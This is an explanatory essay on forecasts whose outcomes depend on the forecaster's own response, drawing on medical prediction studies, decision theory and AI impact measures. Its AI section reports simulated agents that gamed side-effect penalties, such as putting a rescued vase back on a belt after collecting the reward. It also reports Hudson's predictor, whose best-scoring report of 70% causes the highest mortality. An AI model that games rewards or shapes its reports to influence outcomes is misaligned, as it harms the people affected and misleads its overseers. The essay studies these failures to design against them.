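# How an agent should forecast outcomes that depend on its own response

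## Forecasting an outcome one can change

A forecast assigns probabilities to possible outcomes. Many forecasters can also affect the outcome they are forecasting. A central bank forecasts inflation and sets the interest rate that moves it, and a doctor forecasts whether a patient will die and also treats the patient. Most of the theory of forecasting treats the forecaster as an onlooker. Predicting rain doesn't change the chance of rain, for example, so the forecaster only has to estimate a fixed probability. When the outcome depends on the forecaster's own response, the forecaster has to settle what to assume about that response before there is a definite probability to estimate.

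*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), a paper on how to reward AI systems for honest predictions, gives a small example that shows much of the difficulty. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. What chance of death should the unit's predictor report for such a patient?

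A report of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a report of 20% triggers no extra care and leaves the risk at 90%. No single number is accurate under this rule. Hudson notes that a model trained on the results in the usual way, by small corrections towards whatever happened, would never settle and would keep swinging across the 70% threshold.

### What the number assumes

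"The chance that this patient dies" is ambiguous, and at least three kinds of forecast fit the phrase.

An inaction forecast is what the forecaster expects if the agent does nothing. Here it is 90%. The forecaster needs to define "nothing", because a patient in intensive care receives a lot of care even without any extra.

Action-conditional forecasts give the expected result of each available action, such as 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. The forecast for inaction is one of these.

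A policy forecast is what the forecaster expects given the response the agent will actually make. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average of the outcome's probability under each treatment, weighted by how often the policy assigns that treatment. If the unit will give extra care to every patient of this type, the policy forecast is 20%. If it has staff for only half of them and picks at random, the forecast is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%.

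| Forecast | Value for this type of patient | Question it is suited to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction | 90% | How bad is it if the unit leaves things as they are? |
| Action-conditional | 90% with ordinary care, 20% with extra care | Which care should the unit give? |
| Policy | 20%, 90% or something between, depending on what the unit will do | How many of these patients will die here? |

Policy forecasts and inaction forecasts are easy to confuse, and confusing them can do harm. A doctor who mistakes a policy forecast of 20% for an inaction forecast will conclude that the patient is fairly safe without the extra care, when the figure is that low only because of the extra care. An auditor who makes the opposite mistake, and reads the 90% inaction forecast as a policy forecast, will find that one patient in five died and conclude that the predictor was badly wrong.

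The inaction forecast is also not enough for choosing a treatment, although hospitals often use it that way. A high risk of death shows that a patient is in danger, but not whether a treatment would help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares two high-risk patients who might go on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. High risk may well mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, but ECMO might help a patient at similarly high risk who has already had a transplant. To distinguish the two cases, a hospital needs to forecast each patient's outcome both with and without ECMO.

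### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that picks the fastest road away from a concert. So many drivers then take that road that it is no longer the fastest. The influence can make a prediction less likely to come true, as in this example, or more likely.

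A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because of how somebody used it. This is close to the definition King and Mertens give in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. One patient has severe lung failure and has had a stem-cell transplant, and a model trained on past records predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies, as forecast. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, in which nobody like this patient received ECMO, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%.

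A self-defeating forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts. In an example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians immediately give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the drop doesn't happen. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk, and more effective treatment makes it appear less accurate.

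Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, apply one test to both: a forecast is correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes that results from issuing it. By that test the original 9% was slightly off, since nobody in the example survived without ECMO. The retrained 0% passes, because the hospital acts on it and nobody survives. A forecast that passes is called self-consistent, and the ECMO case shows why self-consistency should not be treated as a mark of quality. King and Mertens point out that a self-fulfilling forecast is also harder to recognize as a failure because it matches the record, whereas a self-defeating one produces a visible error that may prompt someone to look for the cause.

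### Advisers and agents

In Hudson's setting, the predictor only advises. It reports numbers, and a separate decision-maker, whom economists call the principal, acts on them. Because the report influences the principal's action, a predictor trained for accuracy could learn to choose its report partly for that influence.

King and Mertens make the same distinction between the predictor and the "employer" of a prediction, and note that the two may be the same party. An agent that forecasts and then chooses is both. It has no one else to influence with the forecast, and it can compare its forecasts for each possible action before it acts. Its difficulty is that the outcome depends on its own response, which it has not yet chosen. If a doctor says "this patient has a 20% chance of dying" because she intends to give the extra care, she is partly forecasting what will happen to the patient and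 partly announcing a plan. King and Mertens think the word "prediction" no longer applies once everyone involved treats the statement only as a means of producing the outcome. The doctor's statement does not go that far, because she cannot control whether the patient responds to the care.

### Notation and scoring

The conditional probability of an outcome Y given an action A is P(Y | A) = P(A and Y) / P(A). It is also called the evidential probability because it is the probability of Y after learning that A has happened. It is undefined if P(A) is zero.

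An agent often wants to know how likely Y would be if it set A itself. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) contrasts the outcomes one would observe if a variable happened to have a certain value with those one would observe if one set it to that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of Y in the second case as P(Y | do(A)), the interventional probability. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(x) as an operation on a causal model that replaces whatever normally determines the variable X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

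The two can differ a great deal. Suppose half the unit's patients are of the type above and always get extra care. The other half are milder cases who never get it, and who would die 5% of the time with ordinary care and 2% of the time with extra care. In the unit's records, P(death | extra care) is 20% and P(death | ordinary care) is 5%, so extra care appears to raise the risk of death. The interventional probabilities are the death rates if every patient got the same care. They are 11% for extra care (the average of 20% and 2%) and 47.5% for ordinary care (the average of 90% and 5%), so extra care lowers the risk. It appears harmful in the records because only the sicker patients get it.

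To get from forecasts to a choice, decision theorists use expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o),

where U(o) measures how desirable outcome o is and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. Give survival a utility of 100 and death 0, and charge 10 for the extra staff time. Extra care then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and ordinary care has 0.1 × 100 = 10. The formula takes the action-conditional forecasts as its input. It leaves open how to read the subscript in P_A(o): evidential decision theorists use P(o | A), and causal decision theorists use a probability that tracks what the act would bring about. For a patient whose type the unit knows, and with nothing else linking the care to survival, the readings agree.

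The remaining tool is a score for forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to misreport their beliefs. The version now common for yes-or-no events is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 90% forecast of death scores 0.01 if the patient dies and 0.81 if the patient lives. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for every possible result, which doubles these figures.

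If nobody acts on the forecast, the risk stays at 90% and a report of f has an expected score of 0.9(1 − f)² + 0.1f². This is lowest, at 0.09, when f = 0.9, so the honest report is best. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. Under the unit's rule, however, a report of 90% leads to extra care and a 20% risk, so its expected score is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65. A report of exactly 70% does not exceed the threshold, so the patient gets no extra care, the risk stays at 90%, and the expected score is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13. No other report does better. Hudson therefore says that the optimal prediction in the example is exactly 70%, and that it causes the highest mortality. Under the Brier score, the honest report is guaranteed to be best only when the report does not affect the outcome.

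### The order of work

The natural solution is to work in a fixed order. The unit first estimates the action-conditional forecasts, which are 90% without extra care and 20% with it. It then uses these forecasts to choose extra care. Finally, it reports the policy forecast, 20%, to anyone who has to plan around the result.

This works because the forecast affects the patient only through the unit's response. Hudson observes that once a forecast specifies the response, issuing it no longer changes the outcome it predicts. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast is linked to the outcome only through whatever the forecaster conditions on. The order also requires the unit to compare two numbers instead of testing one against 70%, as its old rule did. If the unit applied the old rule to the final 20%, it would cancel the care on which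 the 20% depends.

The proviso about other links matters in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. A prediction of high risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could perhaps account for this by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. But applicants who know about the model may also change their payment habits to influence its prediction, and separate forecasts for each rate don't account for that.

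In medicine, the action-conditional approach is called "prediction under intervention". Balcarcel and colleagues favour it over models that ignore treatment, but warn that it needs very good data, ideally from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why past patients got the treatments they did.

Even with good data, the order is hard to follow in some cases, because an act can be evidence about the world without having any effect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two players who have no contact but are so alike that each can expect the other to choose as he does. If one player cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. The question "What happens if I cooperate?" then has two different answers, P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)), and the agent has to pick one before it can start.

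The order also assumes that the agent can leave its choice open while it estimates what each action would do. That may not be possible for an agent whose model of the world includes itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the extreme case of an ideal reasoner that knows its own program. Standard probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, and a true statement of what the program will output is a logical truth, so the reasoner should already know what it will do. The actions it will not take then have probability zero, and P(Y | A) is undefined when A is one of those actions.

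The agent sees only the result of the action it takes. Boeken and colleagues distinguish "observational" correctness, which concerns actions that have some chance of being taken once the forecast is issued, from "counterfactual" correctness, which concerns actions that have no chance of being taken. If the unit gives extra care to every patient of the type in Hudson's example, it will collect plenty of evidence about the 20% figure and none about the 90% figure. An adviser could therefore misreport the 90% figure without anyone finding out.

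## Choosing what the forecast assumes about the agent's own action

The intensive-care unit in Hudson's example needs an inaction forecast to see whether there is a problem, action-conditional forecasts to choose the care, and a policy forecast to plan around the result.

Forecasters often publish a figure without stating which of these it is. Medical statisticians have worked out the distinctions in the most detail, because their records nearly always mix patients who started a treatment with patients who didn't, and each way of handling the two groups gives a different figure.

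### Four ways to handle a later treatment

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, consider patients who are not on a treatment now but may start it later. A European Medicines Agency guideline distinguishes five strategies for dealing with such treatments in clinical trials, and van Geloven and colleagues adapt four of them to forecasting.

Let X(0) be what the doctor knows about the patient today, T the time until the event (e.g. death), V the time until treatment starts, and h the horizon (e.g. ten years).

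The "ignore treatment" strategy makes no use of V. It gives the risk of the event whether or not the patient starts the treatment:

P(T ≤ h | X(0))

The "composite" strategy counts the start of treatment as an event too, so it gives the risk that either one happens:

P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X(0))

The "while untreated" strategy counts the event only if it comes before the treatment. Once a patient starts treatment, that patient can no longer add to the risk:

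P(T ≤ h and T < V | X(0))

The "hypothetical" strategy gives the risk if the treatment never starts. Here T^(v=∞) is the time at which the event would happen if V were infinite:

P(T^(v=∞) ≤ h | X(0))

In Pearl's notation this is P(T ≤ h | do(V = ∞), X(0)). Only this one of the four sets the treatment by intervention, while the other three leave it to doctors' usual practice.

van Geloven and colleagues applied all four to 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The event was death and the treatment was a kidney transplant, which 749 of the patients received. These are the ten-year figures for a 50-year-old starting on haemodialysis, the kind in which a machine filters the blood:

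| Strategy | Ten-year figure | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical | 59–62% | How likely am I to die if nobody performs transplants? |
| Ignore treatment | 43% | How likely am I to die, given that I may get a transplant? |
| While untreated | 34% | How likely am I to die before I get a transplant? |
| Composite | 95% | How likely am I to die or get a transplant? |

The hypothetical figure is a range because the statisticians estimated it in four ways.

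The figures are consistent. If 34% of such patients die waiting for a transplant and 95% either die waiting or receive one, about 61% receive one. The 43% then consists of the 34% who die waiting and about 9% who die after a transplant. In the hypothetical case, the 61% don't receive transplants, and many more of them die. These sums are approximate because each figure comes from a separate statistical model.

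The hypothetical figure is an inaction forecast. The ignore-treatment figure is a policy forecast that assumes the policy Dutch doctors followed when the data were collected. The other two figures also depend on that policy. For example, if twice as many donor kidneys became available, the while-untreated risk would fall even though nobody's disease had changed.

For this reason van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the hypothetical risk can inform a decision to start the treatment. The other three are accurate as long as doctors go on treating patients as before, but a doctor who uses one of them to decide whom to treat changes that practice. *From algorithms to action* likewise argues that in cancer care an ordinary outcome model assumes treatment decisions will stay the same, so it can't show what a new way of deciding would achieve.

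The composite figure would be an especially poor guide. In the kidney data, the composite curves for 50-year-olds and 70-year-olds are very similar, because younger patients are less likely to die but more likely to get a transplant. A health service planning its dialysis capacity could still use the figure, since subtracting it from 100% gives the chance of being alive and still on dialysis after ten years, which is 5%. The figure also makes sense when the treatment is a sign of a bad outcome, as when surgeons reopen a blocked artery just before a heart attack.

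The while-untreated figure suits treatments with a waiting list. A patient waiting for a liver may well want to know the chance of dying before one arrives.

Even the right forecast for inaction covers only one of the agent's options. *Predicting time-to-event outcomes under different intervention strategies*, a doctoral thesis from Leiden (Prosepe, 2025), describes a hospital with few intensive-care beds. The hospital needs each patient's untreated risk if it reserves the beds for those who would do worst without one, and the treated risk if it reserves them for those who would do best with one.

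A third rule uses both forecasts and gives priority to the patients whose two forecasts differ most. Prosepe tested this rule for liver transplants, using records from Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs across several European countries. The current system ranks patients mainly by the MELD score, a measure of how likely they are to die of liver disease. Prosepe estimated that ranking them by expected benefit instead would add 0.46 years of life per transplanted patient over three years. This estimate assumes that the new rule would not change the waiting list, which is doubtful.

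### Treatment drop-in

Many forecasters try to estimate the untreated risk by leaving out patients who are already on the treatment. But some of the remaining patients may start it during the study, which statisticians call "treatment drop-in". If the treatment is effective, it prevents some events in those patients, so the estimate of untreated risk is too low.

QRISK3, a calculator that British family doctors use, has this flaw. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and national guidelines suggest considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, if the chance is above 10%. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later. A person may appear at low risk because similar people went on to take the drug.

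The error depends on how many people start treatment and how well it works. If everyone has the same untreated risk R, a share q start treatment immediately, and treatment cuts their risk by a fraction r, the recorded risk will be R(1 − qr). If q is 30% and r is 25%, a true untreated risk of 20% is recorded as 18.5%.

Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, used the records of 1,678,727 people in England to measure the error. About one in seven started statins during the study. Earlier trials had found that statins cut the risk by 25%, and the researchers used this figure to estimate the risk without statins. This raised the average estimated ten-year risk from 17.3% to 18.5% for men of 65, and from 9.91% to 10.4% for women of the same age.

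The average for these women crosses the 10% threshold, but the correction made little difference to who would be offered statins across the whole population, because most people are not close to the threshold. Every man over 69 and every woman over 76 in the study was above it whichever model the researchers used.

In *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018) found a clearer error in a similar set of records. Of nearly three million patients, 5.7% started statins after the study began. A model that did not account for this significantly underpredicted the risk for patients who stayed off statins, while the predictions of a model that adjusted for it were almost exactly right on average.

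Drop-in matters far more in the kidney data. The drug cuts risk by 25%, so it could lower the recorded risk by at most a quarter even if everybody started it, and only a minority did. But most 50-year-olds on dialysis get a transplant, which greatly improves their chances. A doctor who mistook the 43% for the untreated risk would underestimate that risk by 16 to 19 percentage points.

### Forecasts that do not match their stated purpose

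*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong when doctors use ordinary forecasts to choose treatments. It examines three common ways of building a model.

One approach is to include the treatment as a predictor and then switch it on or off. A New Zealand model of heart disease estimates one woman's risk at 11% if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. She should not stop taking it. The medication most likely looks harmful because the people who get it are in poorer health, which is also why extra care looked harmful in the unit's records.

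Another approach is to use data from only treated or only untreated patients. The 2024 paper cites a review of 58 studies that forecast how patients would fare on ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it. Such a model gives at most the forecast for one action, without a forecast for the alternative to compare it with.

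The third option is to ignore treatment, which gives the risk "under current care". A low risk then doesn't show that a patient could manage with less treatment. The best-known case is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Its developers hoped that doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model put patients with asthma in the low-risk group because hospitals had been giving them intensive care and most had done well. Sending them home would have removed the care that made their risk low.

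Reviewers have measured how common such mismatches are in only a few areas. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) first reported a review of 33 prognostic models for Covid-19, all published by 5 May 2020. According to Prosepe's thesis, 64% of these models were recommended for treatment decisions they could not support, and for 21% it was unclear what the predicted risk meant. These percentages may not hold for clinical models in general.

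The 64% were 21 papers. Twelve never mentioned treatments that patients might receive later, five mentioned them but left them out of the analysis, and four counted treatment as part of the outcome. Seven more papers made up the unclear 21%. Only the remaining five matched their analysis to their aim, which was to forecast a composite outcome. None of the 33 papers estimated patients' risk without treatment.

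Researchers produced these models in the first months of a pandemic, and an earlier review had rated most of them at high risk of bias, so the 64% may overstate the problem elsewhere. The ECMO figure of 11 in 58 is much lower, but it counts only studies that gave the decision as their primary aim. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. For five of the models, researchers did not report how they had handled transplants. For another three, they excluded patients who later got a transplant, which no doctor can do when making a forecast for a new patient.

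The mismatches may exist partly because few researchers had developed methods for the right forecast. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) screened about 5,000 health papers published by the end of 2019 and found 13 that met their criteria.

Policy forecasts still have uses. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim by other psychiatrists that any non-causal model is futile at best and harmful at worst. They reply that an ordinary model is meant to predict how likely an outcome is and doesn't have to establish what would change the outcome. They are right as long as nobody uses the model to choose the treatment that its predictions assume. *The risks of risk assessment* itself accepts care planning and psychological support as proper uses. Prosepe adds recruiting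 patients for trials of new treatments, where researchers want people who are at high risk despite current care.

### What counts as doing nothing

An inaction forecast needs a definition of inaction, and small differences in the definition can change the figure a great deal.

Suppose the intensive-care unit can postpone extra care by one day. One patient in ten dies on that first day. The rest then get the extra care, but because it comes late, 30% of them die. The total risk of death is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%. If the unit never gives extra care, the risk is 90%. Both figures are forecasts for "no extra care today".

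Lin and colleagues draw this distinction for statins. A forecast can be for people who don't take a statin at the outset, whatever they do later, or for people who stay off statins throughout. The first suits a patient who could reconsider next year, while the second shows the drug's value over the whole period.

Prosepe had to define inaction separately for each treatment. For liver patients, it meant never assigning a liver, which involves a new decision every time an organ becomes available. For premature babies who might need blood platelets, it meant no transfusion for three days.

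Action had to be defined as carefully as inaction. Prosepe had planned to forecast the result of "a transfusion within six hours", but babies often receive several transfusions, so the forecast was actually for a transfusion within six hours followed by whatever later transfusions doctors usually give. A forecast that assumes an action also includes an assumption about what the agent does afterwards.

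The definition also has to cover other treatments. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, point out that a doctor who prescribes a statin may also recommend exercise, a better diet and quitting smoking. A forecast of risk "without treatment" could exclude the statin alone or all of these. Prosepe suggests assuming that a treatment will continue as usual if the decision won't affect how doctors use it. For example, a hospital deciding who gets an intensive-care bed can assume it will keep giving antiviral drugs as usual.

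The forecast also depends on what it assumes about other people's responses. Suppose our unit never gives extra care, but a neighbouring hospital takes a third of these patients and treats them at once. The risk is then 20%/3 + 2 × 90%/3, or about 67%, compared with 90% if nobody gives extra care. A unit deciding whether to act should normally use the 67% figure, because the neighbour's help is part of the result of its own inaction. The 90% figure shows how much the patients need care from somebody.

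People may also behave differently if they know they won't get help. Van Geloven and colleagues describe the hypothetical strategy as imagining a world where the treatment doesn't exist. To estimate the risk in that world from real records, they have to assume that a patient's untreated risk is the same in both worlds. The assumption would fail if, for example, people exercised more because statins didn't exist, since their risk would then differ from that of a patient in our world who simply wasn't given the drug.

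### Inaction baselines for AI systems

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase, but its designers can't list every object it should leave alone. One proposal is to penalize the agent for its overall impact on the world. To measure that impact, the designers need a baseline, which is a forecast or reconstruction of the world without the agent's actions.

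Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step a total reward of

r − β d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state that results from the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

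The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Because the world changes by itself, this baseline doesn't forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, so with two of the three impact measures, the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it.

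A better baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. In another test, however, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after saving it the agent keeps being penalized for the difference. With several of the measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

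The third baseline is stepwise inaction, which compares the result of the latest action with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline avoided the bad behaviour in both tests.

Permanent and stepwise inaction are the same at the agent's first step. They differ later because permanent inaction removes everything the agent has done since the start, while stepwise inaction removes only the latest action. After the rescue, the forecast for "doing nothing" is a broken vase under permanent inaction and an intact vase under stepwise inaction.

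The same choice comes up in medicine when a patient has taken statins for five years. "No statins" could mean that the patient never took them or that the patient stops now. Stopping now is the relevant meaning for deciding on next year's prescription, because nobody can undo the past five years. Never having taken them is the relevant comparison for judging how much good the prescription has done in total.

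Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, just as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent is never penalized for it. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by simulating the world with the action and the world without it, keeping the agent inactive afterward in both, and comparing what happens later. The vase breaks only in the world where the agent placed it on the belt.

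The correction penalizes the agent for setting the damage in motion but gives it no reason to prevent the damage afterwards, because by then the vase will fall if the agent does nothing. Vika (2020) discusses this conflict in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent should sometimes undo its earlier effects, as when it has put a vase in danger, and sometimes leave them in place, as when it has rescued one. Neither definition of inaction distinguishes these cases, because they differ in which effects people want.

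Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as inaction at a single moment. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose 2017 work Krakovna and colleagues cite, define it as the system never having been turned on. Krakovna and colleagues use an action that has the same effect as switching the system off for one step. The two definitions can lead to different worlds, because people who never turned on a system would probably have made other arrangements, while people with an idle one may still be relying on it.

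Switching off may not be neutral either. If an agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car. An agent with that baseline therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving normally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that works for every task. It is easier in the intensive-care unit, where the recognizable default is "ordinary care" rather than literally doing nothing, which would mean withdrawing the ventilator.

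### Reporting an inaction forecast that will not come true

A unit that gives extra care to every patient of a certain type knows that its 90% forecast will not come true for any of them. Central banks face a similar question when they publish forecasts that assume they will hold their interest rate constant.

The figure is still worth reporting, mainly because it shows what the action achieves. In the kidney data, the transplant programme's estimated effect on 50-year-olds is the difference between 43% and about 60%.

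A forecast that assumes the action isn't taken is also easier to use elsewhere. Sperrin and colleagues describe a model from a region where patients with severe heart failure usually get a transplant. A policy forecast from there would put patients' risk much too low in a region with few donor hearts. A forecast for patients without a transplant avoids that error.

Sperrin and colleagues add the practical argument that doctors already use ordinary forecasts as though they gave the risk without treatment. They doubt that discouraging this would help, and would rather give doctors the figure they think they already have.

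The strongest reason against reporting it is that, as with the unit's 90%, nobody can check it directly if every patient gets the treatment. Xu and colleagues had to test their statin-free forecasts against survival times they had adjusted themselves, using the same 25% effect they had built into the forecasts. Sperrin and colleagues note that such a test can't show whether the 25% is right.

The estimate can also be wrong without any obvious sign. Prosepe compared the four strategies on 22,251 Dutch patients in hospital with Covid-19, with admission to intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the 28-day risk was 40% with treatment ignored and 39% on the hypothetical strategy. If intensive care saves lives, the risk without it should be higher. Prosepe attributes the error to missing data, including oxygen levels, which affect both who goes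 to intensive care and who dies. Here theory showed that the hypothetical estimate was too low, but an estimate of 45% would have looked plausible and could still have been wrong.

People may also mistake an inaction forecast for a prediction. A 50-year-old dialysis patient who hears only "about 60%" will plan for a worse future than the one doctors expect. Van Geloven and colleagues imagine a conversation that avoids this. The doctor first gives the 59–62% and explains that it assumes no transplants. When the patient asks whether they might get one, the doctor gives the 43% and explains that this assumes transplants remain as available as they have been.

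These objections affect how to report the forecast more than whether to report it. The forecast is worth reporting when someone could still decide not to act, or has to judge whether the action's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It should appear with its definition of inaction and the policy forecast. If stopping isn't a realistic option, as with the driver on the winding road, a forecast for the least demanding realistic option is more useful.

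The forecaster can also define the forecast so that it can be checked against real cases. van Geloven and colleagues note that if all patients of some kind get treatment after a year, there are no data on their untreated risk beyond that year, and the forecaster may have to shorten the horizon. Some premature babies go three days without a transfusion, so Prosepe could compare a forecast that assumed no transfusion for three days with real cases. A forecast that assumed the baby would never receive one would have had far fewer cases to draw on.

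## Estimating what each action would bring about

Once a forecaster has defined the available actions, it needs the probability of each outcome under each action. Decision theorists usually begin with "states", the different ways the world might be. They work out what each action would lead to in each state and weight the results by the probabilities of the states.

Estimating what an action would bring about is simple if the relevant state is equally probable whatever the agent does, as rain is for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But the probability that a patient survives varies with what the doctor does, which is an example of act–state dependence. This dependence can arise because the act causes the state or because the act is a sign of it, and an agent that confuses the two can badly misjudge its options.

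### Why dominance reasoning can fail

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he concludes that he shouldn't study. Doctors in an intensive-care unit could argue in the same way that extra care is wasted both on patients who will live and on patients who will die.

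One act "dominates" another if it gives a better result in every state. Not studying dominates studying here, but the student's argument still fails because studying makes passing more likely.

In the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, a state S has a single probability P(S), which applies to every act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S) U(A, S)

Here U(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S. The formula always ranks a dominant act highest, since it weights the results of every act by the same probabilities. It is therefore reliable only if the states don't depend on the acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed this restriction, an improvement on Savage according to the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*. His formula, the basis of evidential decision theory, uses the probability of the state given the act:

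EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) U(A, S)

Another textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through the student's case. Passing is worth 1 if the student studies and 5 if not, while failing is worth −8 if the student studies and −2 if not. The chance of passing is 90% with studying and 20% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Studying is therefore better, even though it is worse by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails.

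Causal decision theorists use the interventional probability instead:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) U(A, S)

There are several other ways to write it. David Lewis, for example, averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the versions lead to equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions.

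For the student, Jeffrey's formula and the causal one agree as long as studying is linked to passing only by making it more likely. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show where they can come apart. Let s be a hidden state, something that the agent can't see or affect but that may influence both its act and the outcome Y. Then

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | s, A) P(s | A)

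P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | s, A) P(s)

Only the last factor differs, because an evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state based on the act it is considering and a causal agent doesn't.

### Learning from one's own record

Suppose a hospital has treated 2,000 patients, half of them severe cases and half mild. Severe cases have a 60% risk of death untreated and 40% treated. For mild cases the risks are 10% and 5%. The doctors treated 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. If deaths exactly match the risks, the record looks like this:

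| | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 360 of 900 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

As in the intensive-care unit's records, treatment looks harmful overall although it helps both groups, because the treated patients were mostly severe cases.

To correct for this, the hospital should apply the treated and untreated death rates in each severity group to everyone in that group. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and treating no one gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. This is the formula for P(Y | do(A)), with severity as s. It works only because these doctors, unlike those in the intensive-care unit, left some severe cases untreated and treated some mild ones.

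Medical researchers call the problem "confounding by indication" because the reason for giving a drug is linked to the outcome (*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, 2026). In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies in which clinicians treated sicker patients differently, to find out how far poor adjustment for severity could make a treatment seem useless or harmful.

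The correction also requires a record of severity. Suppose the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and wrote down only the treatment and the result. An agent that later learned from this record would see only the bottom row and stop treating people. The overall death rate would rise from 25.75% to 35%. But that is still lower than the 36.5% recorded for treated patients, so the agent would have no reason to resume treatment.

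Researchers can partly make up for a missing variable, for example by using other variables as proxies. An agent that is still acting can also collect better data by sometimes choosing at random. If it decides whom to treat by tossing a coin, severe cases will on average be equally common among treated and untreated patients, and the raw death rates will estimate the interventional probabilities.

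Choosing actions at random can give misleading estimates of their outcomes if others respond to the agent's usual behaviour. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. Stealing might be profitable as a random experiment, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but an agent that routinely stole would probably not get the job.

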